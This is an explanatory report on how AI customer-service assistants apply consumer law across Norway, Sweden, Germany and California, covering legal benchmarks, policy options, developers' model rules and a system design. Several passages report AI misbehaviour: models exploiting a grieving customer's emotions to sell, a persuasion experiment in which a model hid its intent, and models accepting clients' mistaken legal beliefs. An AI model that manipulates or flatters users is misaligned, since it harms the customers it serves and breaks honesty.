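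The near-perfect scores in the first two columns should be read with some caution, because the selection procedure removed many questions that models find hard. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other models independently agreed on the answer and its legal basis, and legal reviewers then checked it. A score of 98% therefore does not mean that a model would answer 98% of ordinary questions about German law correctly.

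The selection procedure also makes the low matching scores puzzling. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models that had to agree on the answers, yet their successors, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed more than half of the matching questions. GPT-5.6 assigned the right conclusion to California only 47% of the time, while the older and generally weaker Llama 3.3 70B did so 78% of the time. Some of these failures may have come from how the models handled the task's format, not from confusion about the law. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max still show a gap, but its true size is uncertain.

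Smaller models made mistakes even when the question named the country, and they usually did worst on German law. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, correctly answered 95% of the Chinese questions, 90% of the Californian ones and 57% of the German ones. A shop that chooses a small model to save money may therefore give its German customers wrong legal information.

All the models were much worse at citing the law than at choosing the right conclusion. On questions about one country, the four models in the table scored between 46 and 61 out of 100 for their citations. An assistant might therefore correctly tell a customer that she can return her phone but cite the wrong section of the statute.

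### Why looking up the law helped little

Yang and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Their system first identified the country and then searched that country's laws. This helped some models choose the right conclusion, but it did little to improve the score for getting both the conclusion and the legal source right.

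Even with retrieved passages, a model still has to connect each passage to the correct country's conclusion. Retrieval helps when a model lacks knowledge, but the leading models already seemed to know most of these rules. When a question covers three countries, the model may also receive passages from three legal systems, which gives it more rules to confuse. Further training on examples from the test improved the small models' citations considerably more than retrieval did.

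Retrieval could still work in a shop. The customer in Oslo needs only Norwegian law, and software that has her country on record can leave out the other passages. The result is mainly a reason not to give the model every country's rules and expect it to work out which one applies.

### What a matching test shows about one customer

A shop's assistant talks to one customer and needs one country's rule. It rarely has to compare China, California and Germany, so the task that names a country is closer to its work than the matching task is. The 40.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore does not mean that an assistant running on it would give most customers the wrong country's law.

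Jurisdiction binding matters when several countries' rules appear in the same conversation, as they would if the shop put the rules for Germany, Sweden, Norway and California into one system prompt for all customers. This could also happen when a customer who lives in Berlin writes from a hotel in San Francisco and mentions both places. *CROSSLEX* tested neither situation, but the matching results give reason to expect mistakes in both.

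The test is also easier than a real chat because each question contains all the relevant facts. A customer with a broken phone may not mention when she bought it, where she lived at the time or whether she dropped it.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 461 cases based on Chinese and American court decisions. Each model interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal analysis. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met only 58% of the experts' requirements for follow-up questions and scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. The models did worse with clients who were reluctant to talk or left everything to the lawyer.

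The models also tended to accept a client's mistaken legal theory. If the customer in Berlin writes, "I only had three days to return it, didn't I?", an assistant with this habit might agree and apply an American idea that she introduced. Court disputes are harder than most refund questions, so models would probably score better when helping a shop's customers. But a model that fails to ask a client for important facts may also fail to ask a customer where she lives.

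### Nordic law and Nordic languages

There appears to be no published test of how often models apply the wrong country's law to questions in Norwegian, Swedish, Danish, Finnish or Icelandic. The closest substitute is *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026), which tested knowledge of Norwegian law. It asked models without search access for figures such as tax rates, age limits and amounts in kroner, as they stood in legal texts on particular dates.

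Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 46.7% of 880 questions correctly. It got 71% of percentages right, compared with 33% of amounts in kroner. Most of its wrong answers were numbers that appeared nowhere in the provision's recorded history, rather than outdated figures. The questions were in Norway's two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, which made no clear difference overall.

These were hard questions, some of them about figures from as long ago as 2001, and few customers ask a shop about the rates of student support in an earlier year. Nicolaysen also left out deadlines, which are what the customer in Oslo needs to know. The five-year limit for complaints about phones has been stable for years and many websites discuss it, so models may know it much better than an old tax rate. The result does show that a leading model will produce a precise Norwegian figure without knowing the right one.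 (Nicolaysen founded a company that sells evaluations using the same unpublished questions.)

Other Norwegian tests focus on language more than law. *NorEval* (2025) measures how well models understand and write Norwegian, what they know about Norway and how well they follow instructions. The Norwegian Language Council's *Rapport fra test av sprakroboter 2025* examines the quality of chatbots' writing. A model could do well on such tests and still apply another country's law, and its fluent Norwegian might make customers less likely to suspect the mistake.

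Nothing comparable even to *norregel* appears to exist for Swedish, Danish or Finnish law, so a shop that wants to know how its assistant treats customers in Stockholm will have to run its own tests.

### Whether newer models do better

Models probably know the law of large jurisdictions better than they used to. Models from late 2024 made mistakes in 45% of their answers about Los Angeles, while the leading models of 2026 answered nearly every question about California correctly in *CROSSLEX*. But the earlier test required a written summary of a statute and the later one was multiple-choice, so the difference exaggerates the progress.

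The figures for Norway show little improvement. In Nicolaysen's tests, Opus 4.5 answered 45.1% of the questions correctly, Opus 4.6 answered 43.9% and the newer Opus 5.5 answered 46.7%. Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer to 8.9% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for Opus 5.5, but most of that decrease was offset by an increase in wrong or outdated figures, from 46% to 53%. The settings differed somewhat between the two runs, so small differences mean little. A wrong figure is usually worse for a customer than no figure, because she may act on it.

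Newer models are not consistently less likely to assume a country's rules from the language of the prompt. In the study by Wang and Suresh, Gemini 3 Flash used American rules for English prompts slightly more often than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Qwen3-8B used Chinese rules for 38% of Chinese prompts, while the newer and slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B did so for 68%.

No study has tracked jurisdiction binding across several generations of the same model. In *CROSSLEX*, models released in the same year scored from 40% to 87% on the matching task, so a shop could learn little from a model's release date about how well it keeps different countries' laws apart.

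Better legal knowledge cannot stop a model from defaulting to one country's law, because the missing information is where the customer lives. A model could state every European consumer statute correctly and still give a customer in Oslo the wrong rule if nothing in the conversation shows that she lives there. Newer models may be more likely to respond with a clarifying question, but Wang and Suresh did not count these responses separately, so we cannot tell from their results.

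## One strict standard everywhere, or different conduct in each country

A shop that cannot be sure its assistant will apply the right country's law could adopt a strict policy and give every customer the best treatment required by any country where it sells. Under a minimum policy, it would give each customer only what her own country's law requires. Under a common floor, it would hold the assistant to the same honest conduct everywhere and vary only the legal details, such as return periods and guarantee lengths.

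The policies differ most for the customer in Sacramento, whose law gives her the least.

| Situation in Sacramento | Strict policy | Minimum policy | Common floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never asks whether she is talking to a person | The assistant tells her it is an AI | The assistant need not mention it | The assistant tells her it is an AI |
| She wants to return an opened phone on day 10 | The shop accepts it | The return policy decides | The return policy decides |
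| The phone fails after 30 months because of an original fault | The shop repairs it | The shop usually owes nothing | The shop usually owes nothing, but the assistant mentions any claim she may still have |
| She is grieving and turns down the cloud plan | The assistant drops the subject | The assistant may use her grief to sell | The assistant drops the subject |

### Where a strict policy works

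A single strict policy is the easiest to run because the shop writes one system prompt and tests it once. The assistant can answer many questions without knowing where the customer lives, and it doesn't have to keep four countries' rules apart, which the matching results in *CROSSLEX* suggest it might do badly. Customers who pay the same price also get the same treatment.

A single strict standard works well where rules differ only in degree, because a shop that meets the strictest rule also meets the others. AI disclosure is the clearest case, since a notice at the start of the chat and a permanent label satisfy both the EU AI Act and the weaker laws in Maine, Utah and California. A shop that meets Norway's documentation rule for advertising claims will normally meet the FTC's as well.

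These rules cost the shop little, but a right to a refund costs more. Suppose the shop sells 10,000 phones a year in the United States, 5% of buyers would return an opened phone if they could, and each returned phone loses $120 in resale value. Extending the European right of withdrawal to Americans would then cost $60,000 a year, or $6 for every phone sold. The shop might think a reputation for easy returns is worth that much, but its competitors don't have to pay it, so this is a commercial decision, not a compliance one.

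### Where it fails

If the shop gives the assistant its German instructions for all customers, the assistant will tell the customer in Sacramento that the law gives her 14 days to return the phone. That is false even if the shop accepts returns for 14 days. She might buy her next phone elsewhere, believing she has the same right, and find that she cannot return it.

Changing the sentence to "we give you 14 days" for everybody would fix the original error but create another in Berlin, where that wording is probably blacklisted. The shop can offer the same refunds everywhere, but some explanations of them have to differ by country. Giving only the last date for a return avoids both errors but doesn't answer a customer who asks what her legal rights are.

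The strict policy also fails where countries prescribe different wording or forms. Germany requires a cancellation button labeled "Verträge hier kündigen" ("cancel contracts here") or something equally clear. California requires a "click to cancel" link or button next to an online offer meant to persuade a customer to stay. Neither requirement is stricter. The EU's standard notice about the legal guarantee would mislead the customer in Sacramento, because it describes a two-year minimum guarantee that she does not have.

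Sometimes no country's law is the strictest in every respect. Swedish law presumes for two years that a fault was there at delivery, but ends the seller's liability after three years. Finland's presumption lasts only one year, but the seller's liability has no fixed time limit. So a Swedish customer is better off in month 18, while a Finnish customer may be better off in month 40. A shop that combined the more generous part of each law would offer a guarantee that neither country requires.

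### What a minimum policy has in its favour

Consumer rights cost money, and sellers recover at least some of it through prices. Norway's legislature accepted that cost when it made sellers liable for up to five years, while Germany's set the limit at two. California makes shops disclose their return policies but mostly leaves the terms to competition. A shop that gives everyone Norwegian rights makes its German customers pay for protection that their legislature did not require. The minimum policy respects these choices and lets a small trader compete on price with rivals who offer only what the law requires.

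However, the policy only works if the shop knows which country's law applies. The Berlin woman who orders a phone while staying at a hotel in San Francisco may or may not have rights under German law, and the assistant cannot give her the legal minimum until somebody settles that question.

Mistaking a European customer for an American also does more harm than the reverse. Suppose 20,000 European customers a year ask about returning a phone, and the shop's software misidentifies 2% of them as American. If the American policy excludes opened phones, the assistant wrongly turns away 400 people. If each of them keeps an unwanted €600 phone, they have spent €240,000 on phones they had a right to return, and the shop has misled all 400. If the shop mistakenly accepts 400 American returns and loses $120 on each, it loses $48,000, but no customer is worse off.

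A sensible shop would therefore tell the assistant to ask where the customer lived when she ordered, and not to refuse anything until she answers. That already departs from a pure minimum policy. Assuming that the most generous law applies would also be wrong, because the assistant would then tell some Americans they have legal rights that they don't have.

### Pressure where the law allows it

Suppose the customer whose mother has just died lives in Sacramento instead of Stockholm. Under a minimum policy, the assistant could use her loss to sell her the cloud plan, since American law probably would not prohibit it.

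A seller could defend this by saying that the customer is an adult who can close the window, and that human salespeople appeal to emotions all the time. But closing the window protects only people who notice what is happening, and few did in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues when the model hid its intent.

The absence of an American rule also does not show that Americans want to be sold to in this way. Countries can reasonably disagree about who should pay when a phone fails in month 30, because somebody has to bear that cost. Exploiting grief is different because the shop profits from the customer thinking less clearly than usual, whether the customer is in Sacramento or Stockholm.

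Varying conduct by country also has a practical problem. A shop that wants its assistant to pressure customers in one country but not in another has to write both approaches into its instructions. If the assistant then wrongly guesses that a customer in Stockholm is in the United States, it will use the American sales pitch.

### A common floor of honest conduct

A common minimum standard avoids both problems. In every country, the assistant makes no false statements, identifies itself as an AI, does not use a customer's distress to sell to her, and shows her how to cancel when she asks. Return periods, guarantees, notice periods and prescribed wording follow the law of her country. The shop can still praise its phones, suggest a cloud plan and offer a discount to a customer who wants to cancel.

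It is more work than either alternative. The shop needs to know each customer's country, as under the minimum policy, and it gives up some sales that the law would allow, as under the strict one. Somebody also has to decide what belongs in the floor. For example, Norway's marketing law covers offensive advertising, and a shop that applied Norwegian standards of taste worldwide would impose one country's preferences on the rest.

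Discounts are a hard case. In the earlier example, California would probably let the shop advertise the $540 phone as reduced from $600, despite the recent weekend at $520, but EU law would not allow "10% off". The EU's 30-day formula is one technical answer to a general problem, so the floor need not include it. But if the customer in Sacramento asks whether $540 is the lowest recent price, the assistant has to tell her about the $520 weekend, and the shop should reconsider the advertisement if it would be embarrassed by that answer.

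Despite these difficulties, the common floor is the best of the three policies for an assistant that explains legal rights, because it is the only one that rules out both false statements of law and manipulation that the law allows.

### What AI companies fix in advance

The shop can't choose freely among these policies, because the company that develops its model has usually set its own minimum standard.

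*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. A business that builds on Claude may limit the topics it discusses and give it another name. But whatever the business instructs, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. It should also refuse to help with illegal acts against users, including breaches of consumer protection law. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a different AI character.

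An assistant that runs on Claude could therefore go by "Emma" but should not claim to be a woman in the Sacramento office. This limit is stricter than California's bot law, but following it does not replace the opening notice that EU law requires.

Claude may not help break consumer law, but it can refuse an unlawful instruction only if it recognises which law applies. The instruction "Never accept opened phones" is lawful in Sacramento but not in Berlin, and Claude has no reason to object to it without knowing where the customer lives.

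OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026 and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the top level, called root, and a shop that builds on the model ranks above its customers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revision left this hierarchy essentially unchanged but put more emphasis at root level on preventing violations of applicable law. That should cover an instruction to cheat customers out of their refunds, but it is still difficult to decide which country's law applies.

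Honesty is one of the five values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a relatively small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults, many of which a business can change. A shop should therefore write its own honesty rules into the system prompt instead of relying on the model's defaults.

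In the previous version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) justified giving businesses a lot of freedom by predicting that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. That prediction may hold for an assistant that refuses to discuss returns, since customers notice and can shop elsewhere. It is less convincing for an assistant that covertly steers customers, because they rarely notice.

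OpenAI has adopted something close to a common minimum standard for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. When it adapts a product to a country, it may not override any principle above the lowest level of the Model Spec unless the law requires it. The company also promises to be more open about significant changes in behaviour that it makes because of local laws. It encourages, but does not require, businesses that build on its models to do the same. Mowshowitz reports that the "red-line principles", which include these commitments, are unchanged in the 2026 version.

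As it stood in July 2025, Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* required the businesses that build on its AI services, rather than the models, to disclose AI output so that users are unlikely to believe they are dealing with a real person. A shop that rents its assistant's model through Microsoft may therefore be bound by contract to make a disclosure to a customer in Sacramento that California law does not require. The customer probably couldn't enforce this duty, since the contract is between Microsoft and the shop.

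Microsoft has also drafted a Humanist Code of Conduct for its own models. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the code's overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI, and that it prohibits models from evading human oversight or helping with weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but plans to publish a revised version around the end of 2026 to guide its models from 2027.

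All these texts describe what the companies want, but their models do not always comply, as Anthropic acknowledges in its preface. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, compliance rates for the later GPT-5 models clustered in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. GPT-6 has since replaced them, but a failure rate near theirs would still be too high for a shop to rely on the developer's rules alone.

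### When companies extend EU rules worldwide

Columbia law professor Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article to describe how EU rules spread through markets without a treaty. A company that has to follow a strict EU rule in Europe may find it cheapest to follow it everywhere.

Bradford expects this only if the EU market is too valuable to abandon and the EU has both the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as capital. Finally, varying production or conduct by market must be impossible for the company or cost more than keeping it the same everywhere.

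Whether an online shop follows one standard everywhere usually depends on how hard it is to treat customers differently in each country. EU law required new phones to have USB-C charging ports from the end of 2024, and Apple had already moved its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide, since designing and making two versions of a phone is expensive. A website is much easier to vary by country. Amazon let European Prime members cancel in two clicks from 2022, and a year later the FTC sued the company over how hard it had made cancelling for Americans.

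Bradford's theory therefore suggests that the shop will apply only some EU rules outside Europe. It gains almost nothing by removing the AI notice for Americans, so the notice rule is likely to spread. Refund rights cost money, and software can easily apply them by delivery address, so they are likely to stay in Europe. Language models make this even easier, because the shop can change an assistant's conduct in one country by adding a paragraph to the system prompt instead of redesigning its website.

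The model's developer, by contrast, trains one model for customers in many countries, because training a separate one for each would be very expensive. A habit trained into the model to satisfy European law will probably also appear when someone uses it in Sacramento. This does not prove that the EU is responsible for the fixed rules at Anthropic or OpenAI, since both companies also give their own reasons for valuing honesty.

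### Nordic authorities and Nordic business on EU reform

The choice between the policies matters less where countries have the same law, so European shops have a direct interest in how far the EU harmonises its rules. Nordic regulators and businesses gave the European Commission their views before it proposed the Digital Fairness Act.

The Nordic Consumer Protection Authorities and the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Call for Evidence* (2025), both want the EU to revise its regulation on cross-border enforcement, and both want traders outside the EU to face the same rules as those inside. The authorities want the regulation to state explicitly that it covers non-EU traders, which would remove one argument the Delaware shop might make.

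Both sides also think the enforcers are badly coordinated. According to the authorities, different bodies investigate the same trader over the same practice, and confidentiality rules prevent them from sharing what they find. The authorities want consumer regulators to be able to work with the bodies that supervise the AI Act. For example, if an assistant fails to disclose that it is an AI and also misstates a return period, two authorities may look into the same conversation. The Swedish business group proposes a task force across the Commission's departments for consumer and digital policy.

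The disagreement is about new rules. Svenskt Näringsliv wanted the Commission to improve enforcement without adding legislation, in line with its promise to simplify EU law. It also asked the Commission to keep the Court of Justice's established concept of the average consumer and to be careful about shifting the burden of proof onto businesses.

The authorities, apart from Denmark's, are largely satisfied with the existing general clauses but want specific additions. A free trial should become a paid subscription only if the consumer expressly agrees after the trial ends, and starting a trial should not require payment details. Cancelling should never be harder than subscribing. The authorities also asked the Commission to consider limits on advertising that exploits psychological traits, which an assistant could infer from a conversation more easily than a website can from clicks. In June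 2025 they warned that traders might avoid the rule on free trials by charging one euro, and Busch later criticised the same gap in the Commission's proposal.

The business group is right that a new rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. Weak enforcement also hurts honest shops, because a competitor that ignores the law can undercut them. But the authorities supported a ban on dark patterns because they now have to assess each design separately, and better enforcement does not solve that problem. Assessing each design is especially hard with an assistant, which may word its sales pitch differently for every customer.

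The authorities concede that many designs fall between acceptable and unfair and would still need individual assessment under a ban. They also point out that traders may already have to supply evidence on request, such as the results of A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions. For an assistant, the equivalent would be the versions of its system prompt and the conversations each one produced. An authority could use these to check whether a shop had told its assistant to press customers harder in some countries than in others.

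## Building and testing an assistant that follows local law

Suppose the customer in Oslo writes to the assistant in English: "My phone won't turn on any more. What can I get?" She bought it 30 months ago. She is using a VPN, which routes her internet traffic through another place, so she appears to be in Frankfurt. She needs an answer based on Norwegian law, but her connection points to Germany, and a model may assume American law applies because she writes in English.

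The shop's software can handle her message in a fixed order. It collects signs of where she lives, decides which country applies or asks her, and looks up that country's rule. The model drafts a reply from the rule. The software then checks the draft, sends it and logs it, or passes the conversation to an employee if the case is too hard.

### Finding the customer's country

The applicable law depends mainly on where the customer lived when she ordered, so the software should start with the order, not the chat. It can find the order if she logs in or gives the order number. The home address she gave at the time is the best evidence of where she lived, followed by the billing address. The software should keep the old address if she moves.

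An IP address only shows where a connection comes from, and a VPN can make that almost any country. In her case, the assistant can correct the mistake using her order, because both addresses on it are in Oslo.

The shop gets different signals when a shopping agent contacts it for the customer. The agent's IP address may only reveal where its server is. Shopify, which runs online shops for many traders, requires some agent requests to include the buyer's IP address. This solves the server problem, but a VPN can still hide the buyer's location. When a customer starts a purchase through Google, the shop receives her city, state and ZIP code, according to Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*. The shop can use these details to identify the state as California, but they don't show that she lives there.

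The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard that lets AI agents find and buy products. UCP's *Schema Reference* lists separate fields for the buyer's country and preferred language, so a shop doesn't have to guess one from the other. Both fields are only hints, and a shipping or billing address takes priority over them under UCP's *Checkout Capability*.

That order of priority fails for gifts. If the customer in Berlin sends a phone to her brother in Sacramento, the shipping address is in California, but she may still have German rights. When an order involves two countries, the software should treat this as a conflict rather than default to the shipping address. If the phone breaks, her brother may be the one who writes to the assistant. Contractual rights normally belong to the buyer, so the assistant should find out who placed the order before explaining them.

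### When to ask the customer where she lived

A question about her country delays the answer, and some customers will give up. The shop can weigh that against the risk of applying the wrong law. The assistant should ask if

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the software has the right country, L is the loss from applying the wrong law, and c is the cost of the question. The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the question makes 2% of customers leave the chat and that each lost conversation costs €25, so c is €0.50.

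| Customer's question | p | L | (1 − p) × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | 60% | €0 | €0 | No |
| Who pays the €6 return postage? | 95% | €6 | €0.30 | No |
| Can I return the opened phone? | 98% | €600 | €12 | Yes |
| The phone failed after 30 months, with every address in Oslo | 99.9% | €300 | €0.30 | No |

In the opened phone example, the software would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the country to answer without asking. It can answer the customer in Oslo straight away because her addresses all agree. The reply should still say that it applies Norwegian law, so that she can correct a mistake. Wang and Suresh likewise recommend that a model that doesn't know the user's location ask for it or state which place its answer covers.

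L depends on how much the possible laws differ. If a customer lives in Germany, Sweden or Norway but the software has no record of which, it can answer the day-10 question without asking, because all three countries give her 14 days. It would have to ask about a phone that failed after 30 months, because the three countries' laws differ on that.

L also has to include the customer's loss. If it included only the shop's losses, a wrongly refused refund would count as a saving, and an assistant using the formula would not ask.

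The shop should estimate p from its records, not from a model's output such as "95% confident". It can check how often an address or a combination of addresses matched the country that customers later confirmed. If it matched in 990 of 1,000 cases, p is about 99%.

The formula works only if the customer's answer shows which law applies. "Which country did you live in when you ordered the phone?" is a better question than "Where are you?", because a traveller may answer the second with the location of her hotel. If she lived in the US, the assistant should also ask which state. The applicable law can still be uncertain if she lived in Berlin but bought from a separate American store, and an employee should handle that case.

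### Fetching a rule with dates

Once the software has the country, it looks up a rule that a lawyer has approved. The entry for each rule needs a country, a type of product, the purchase dates it covers, the approved content, its legal source, the lawyer's name and a date for the next review.

Those dates matter because a change in the law may not affect earlier purchases. The EU's 12-month extension after a repair covers only phones sold from 31 July 2026. If the shop kept only the newest rule, the assistant would promise the extension to a customer in Berlin who bought her phone in 2024. Copying the EU's start date into the Norwegian entry would also be a mistake, since Norway has to adopt such rules separately.

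Shopify's *Setting up return and cancellation rules* describes a working system that depends on the purchase date. If a shop's return rules were off when a customer bought an item, she can request a return with no time limit. But customers generally can't request the return of an item marked "final sale". A shop that marked an ordinary phone this way would stop the customer in Berlin from using the request form, although she would still have the right to withdraw. The dates in a rule table therefore help only if the rules themselves are lawful.

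### Drafting, checking and logging the reply

The model should receive the customer's question, the facts of her order and the Norwegian rule, without the German or Californian ones. If someone wrote the standing system prompt for Germany and included "phones are covered for two years", the model receives both that figure and the five years in the Norwegian rule, and may use either. The shop should remove every return period, guarantee length and statute from that prompt and keep them in the rule entries.

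Models can miscount days, so ordinary code should calculate the deadlines. Code can also compare each period, amount and country in the draft with the rule entry and block the reply if any of them differ. This would catch "two-year EU guarantee" in a reply to a user in Oslo.

Omissions are harder to catch. A draft might correctly give the five-year limit but leave out that the fault must have existed at delivery. A second model can look for such gaps, but it may default to the same jurisdiction as the first, so it needs the rule entry too.

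The log should contain the message, the reply, the country and the reason for choosing it, along with the versions of the rule, the prompt and the model. It doesn't need to include all the data the software received. Under UCP, businesses should not keep signals such as the buyer's IP address for longer than the transaction requires. An entry such as "Norway, from the billing address" records the country and the reason for choosing it without storing the IP address.

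UCP also lets the order include a copy of the shop's policies as they stood at checkout. The copy helps prove what the shop promised, but it doesn't limit the customer's legal rights.

### Passing hard cases to a person

The assistant should hand off a conversation when the country is still uncertain, when no approved rule covers the question, or when the facts are in dispute, such as when a customer believes the shop concealed a fault.

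The employee who takes over a chat may know only German law, or a deadline may pass while the office is closed until Monday. The assistant should therefore register a complaint or withdrawal before it hands over the chat. It should also show the employee the likely country, the rule entry and the unresolved question, so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

### Rule tables, retrieval and prompts

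In the system described so far, software finds one entry in a rule table by country, product and date. A shop could instead put all the rules in the system prompt, or retrieve rules from a collection of legal documents.

Putting the rules in the prompt is the quickest approach and may be good enough for a shop that sells in one country. With four countries, the model has to pick the right rule from a mixed list. Several leading models did badly on a similar matching task in *CROSSLEX*. Editing one country's rule can also change how the model answers questions about another country.

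Retrieval suits questions that nobody expected, such as whether a customer can return earphones she has tried. In *CROSSLEX*, however, retrieval did little to help models get both the legal conclusion and its source right. A search in German may find a page on Austrian law, and any search may find a repealed rule. The software should filter documents by country and date before searching them.

A rule table always gives the same entry for the same facts, but it takes a lot of work to write. Twelve questions in four places require 48 entries, and covering the other 49 American states would add 588. The table also has no entry for questions outside those twelve.

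Companies already prefer fixed rules where an agent handles an order. Under UCP, checkout logic must be deterministic, so the same input always produces the same result. An agent may fill the basket, but the customer normally has to review and place the order in an ordinary interface that no model controls. An optional extension lets an agent complete the purchase with cryptographic proof of the customer's authorisation.

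These systems process orders but don't explain legal rights. There appears to be no published trial of the three methods in a shop's assistant, so designers have to choose between them by considering how each one fails. A sensible design would use a rule table for rights, deadlines and amounts, and retrieval from approved documents for rarer questions. The prompt would cover conduct that is the same in every country, such as honesty about being an AI.

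### How commerce standards describe returns

A customer's shopping agent may read a shop's return policy as data and compare it with other shops' policies, without ever talking to the shop's assistant. This works badly if the data doesn't separate the shop's policy from the customer's legal rights.

OpenAI's *Product feed schema* defines the product data that shops can upload for use in OpenAI's services. It has a yes/no field for whether the shop accepts returns, a field for the return period in whole days, and a link to the full policy. None of these fields takes a country. For a final-sale item, the shop must answer "no" and leave out the number of days.

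The "no returns" entry can be correct for an opened phone in Sacramento, but it would mislead an agent working for the customer in Berlin. She has 14 days to return the phone whatever the shop's policy is, so an agent that rejected it because of "no returns" would be relying on a restriction that doesn't apply to her. No single value works for both customers, because entering "14" instead would give Californians a return period that the shop may not want to offer.

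The problem is mostly a future one, because standard uploads to OpenAI currently target only the United States. The shared format also provides for Canada and Mexico, but a shop needs OpenAI's agreement to use other markets. If OpenAI extended the format to Germany, it would need separate return fields for each country or separate data for each market.

Shop software can introduce the same limitation. A template from commercetools, which sells software to online retailers, fills OpenAI's field with one number of days for each store. A retailer that serves customers in Berlin and Sacramento through one store would send the same number for both unless it changed the template.

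Google's system is more flexible. According to Google's *Set up your return policies for Shopping ads and free listings*, a shop can create different policies for different countries. It can accept all returns, only defective products, or none, and can add a restocking fee. A shop could therefore describe the German right of withdrawal fairly accurately by accepting opened products for 14 days with no restocking fee.

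But Google's options also let a shop describe a policy that German law doesn't allow. One of Google's examples is a shop that accepts only domestic returns. If an American shop chose this option and directed its business to Germany, its stated policy would be wrong there. Google checks policies before it uses them, but its listed requirements cover points such as clarity and consistency with the website, not each country's consumer law.

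A copy of another Google help page, *Manage your shipping settings*, contains an example for Germany with a 30-day return period, new items only and a €5 restocking fee. In the first 14 days, EU law doesn't let the shop charge a fixed fee for taking the phone back. These terms could be lawful from day 15, when the shop is offering more than the law requires. The format accepts several entries for one country but has no field for marking an entry as a legal right.

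A return period is also a poor guide to a customer's rights when a phone is faulty. Google's *Shopping Ads and free listings return settings* lists defects and changes of mind as separate reasons for a return, but its example uses them only to set the return label and shipping fee. An agent that reads "30 days" could wrongly conclude that the customer in Oslo has no claim after 30 months.

Microsoft has announced that its Merchant Center will support UCP, including data on returns and customer support. Feeds in that format are available to shops in the United States, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Teams With Target, Expands 'UCP' For Loyalty*. *AI shopping agents can read your return policy as data*, an article by Kira, an AI agent at a consulting firm, says Microsoft's guide allows a restocking fee and one exception policy, for instance for clearance stock. A shop following four countries'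 laws would need more than one exception.

UCP itself comes closest to solving the problem. Google introduced it in January 2026, and its other developers include Shopify, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It uses short texts instead of a number, with labels such as "return" or "warranty", which the shop attaches to a product or to the whole order. These texts have no standard country field, but the shop writes them in response to a particular request, so it can check the buyer's country first and send different texts to customers in Berlin and Sacramento.

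The same approach applies to legally required notices. The business has to work out which ones apply, and the agent's platform displays what it receives. This fits consumer law well, because the business is responsible for the information and is better placed than the platform to get legal advice on its own products.

UCP's rule for conflicting policies can still hide a legal right. If two texts have the same label, the one attached more closely to the product replaces the other. Suppose the shop sends "You have 14 days to withdraw by law" for the whole order and "Final sale" for the phone, both labelled as return policies. The agent must ignore the text stating the legal right. UCP's example is an engraved item, which EU law also exempts from withdrawal, but an ordinary phone isn't exempt.

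The shop can avoid this by creating its own label for legal rights, since policies with different labels apply side by side. But an agent that doesn't recognise the label may leave the text out. If the shop also sends the text as a disclosure, the platform must show it beside the product and may not hide it. A standard label for legal rights would be better, because every shop and agent could then handle those rights the same way.

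For now, the four customers would notice little of this, because only the one in Sacramento could use Google's checkout feature for UCP. Google says the feature covers products sold in the United States, Canada and Australia, and Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* mentions the UK as a later step.

### Tests that change one thing

Before launch, the shop needs to know whether the assistant applies the right law and whether irrelevant details affect its answers. A paired test runs the same conversation twice with one difference.

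| What changes | Situation | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Country, from Norway to Germany | The phone failed after 30 months | The limit changes from five years to two |
| Language, from Norwegian to English | The same question from Oslo | The rights stay the same |
| Country, from Sweden to California | A grieving customer turns down the cloud plan | The assistant drops the subject in both |
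| Purchase date, from 30 to 31 July 2026 | A repair under the guarantee in Berlin | Only the later buyer hears about the extra 12 months |

To change only the country, the tester edits the order record and leaves the message alone. The message must not contain clues to the country, such as a price in kroner. To change only the language, the tester translates the message. Somebody fluent in both languages should check that the two versions mean the same thing, as Wang and Suresh did with their English and Chinese prompts.

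Suppose the shop runs 200 pairs in Norwegian and English, and both versions are correct in most of them. In 14 pairs only the Norwegian answer is correct, and in 2 only the English one is. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 240 such tests. The shop should then look for English prompts or documents that bring in another country's law.

Paired tests miss errors that affect both versions. If the Norwegian rule entry wrongly gives three years, the assistant will give the same wrong answer in both languages. Testers should therefore also compare each answer with one a lawyer has approved. Code can compare the numbers, but people should judge at least a sample of the full replies. Wang and Suresh used human graders partly because a model might judge answers by its own default country.

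### How many conversations to test

Suppose the assistant makes a mistake in 1% of conversations about one situation in one country. The chance that 300 independent conversations contain no mistake is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if the shop tests 300 conversations and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. More generally, if it finds no mistakes in n conversations, the error rate is below roughly 3/n at the same confidence.

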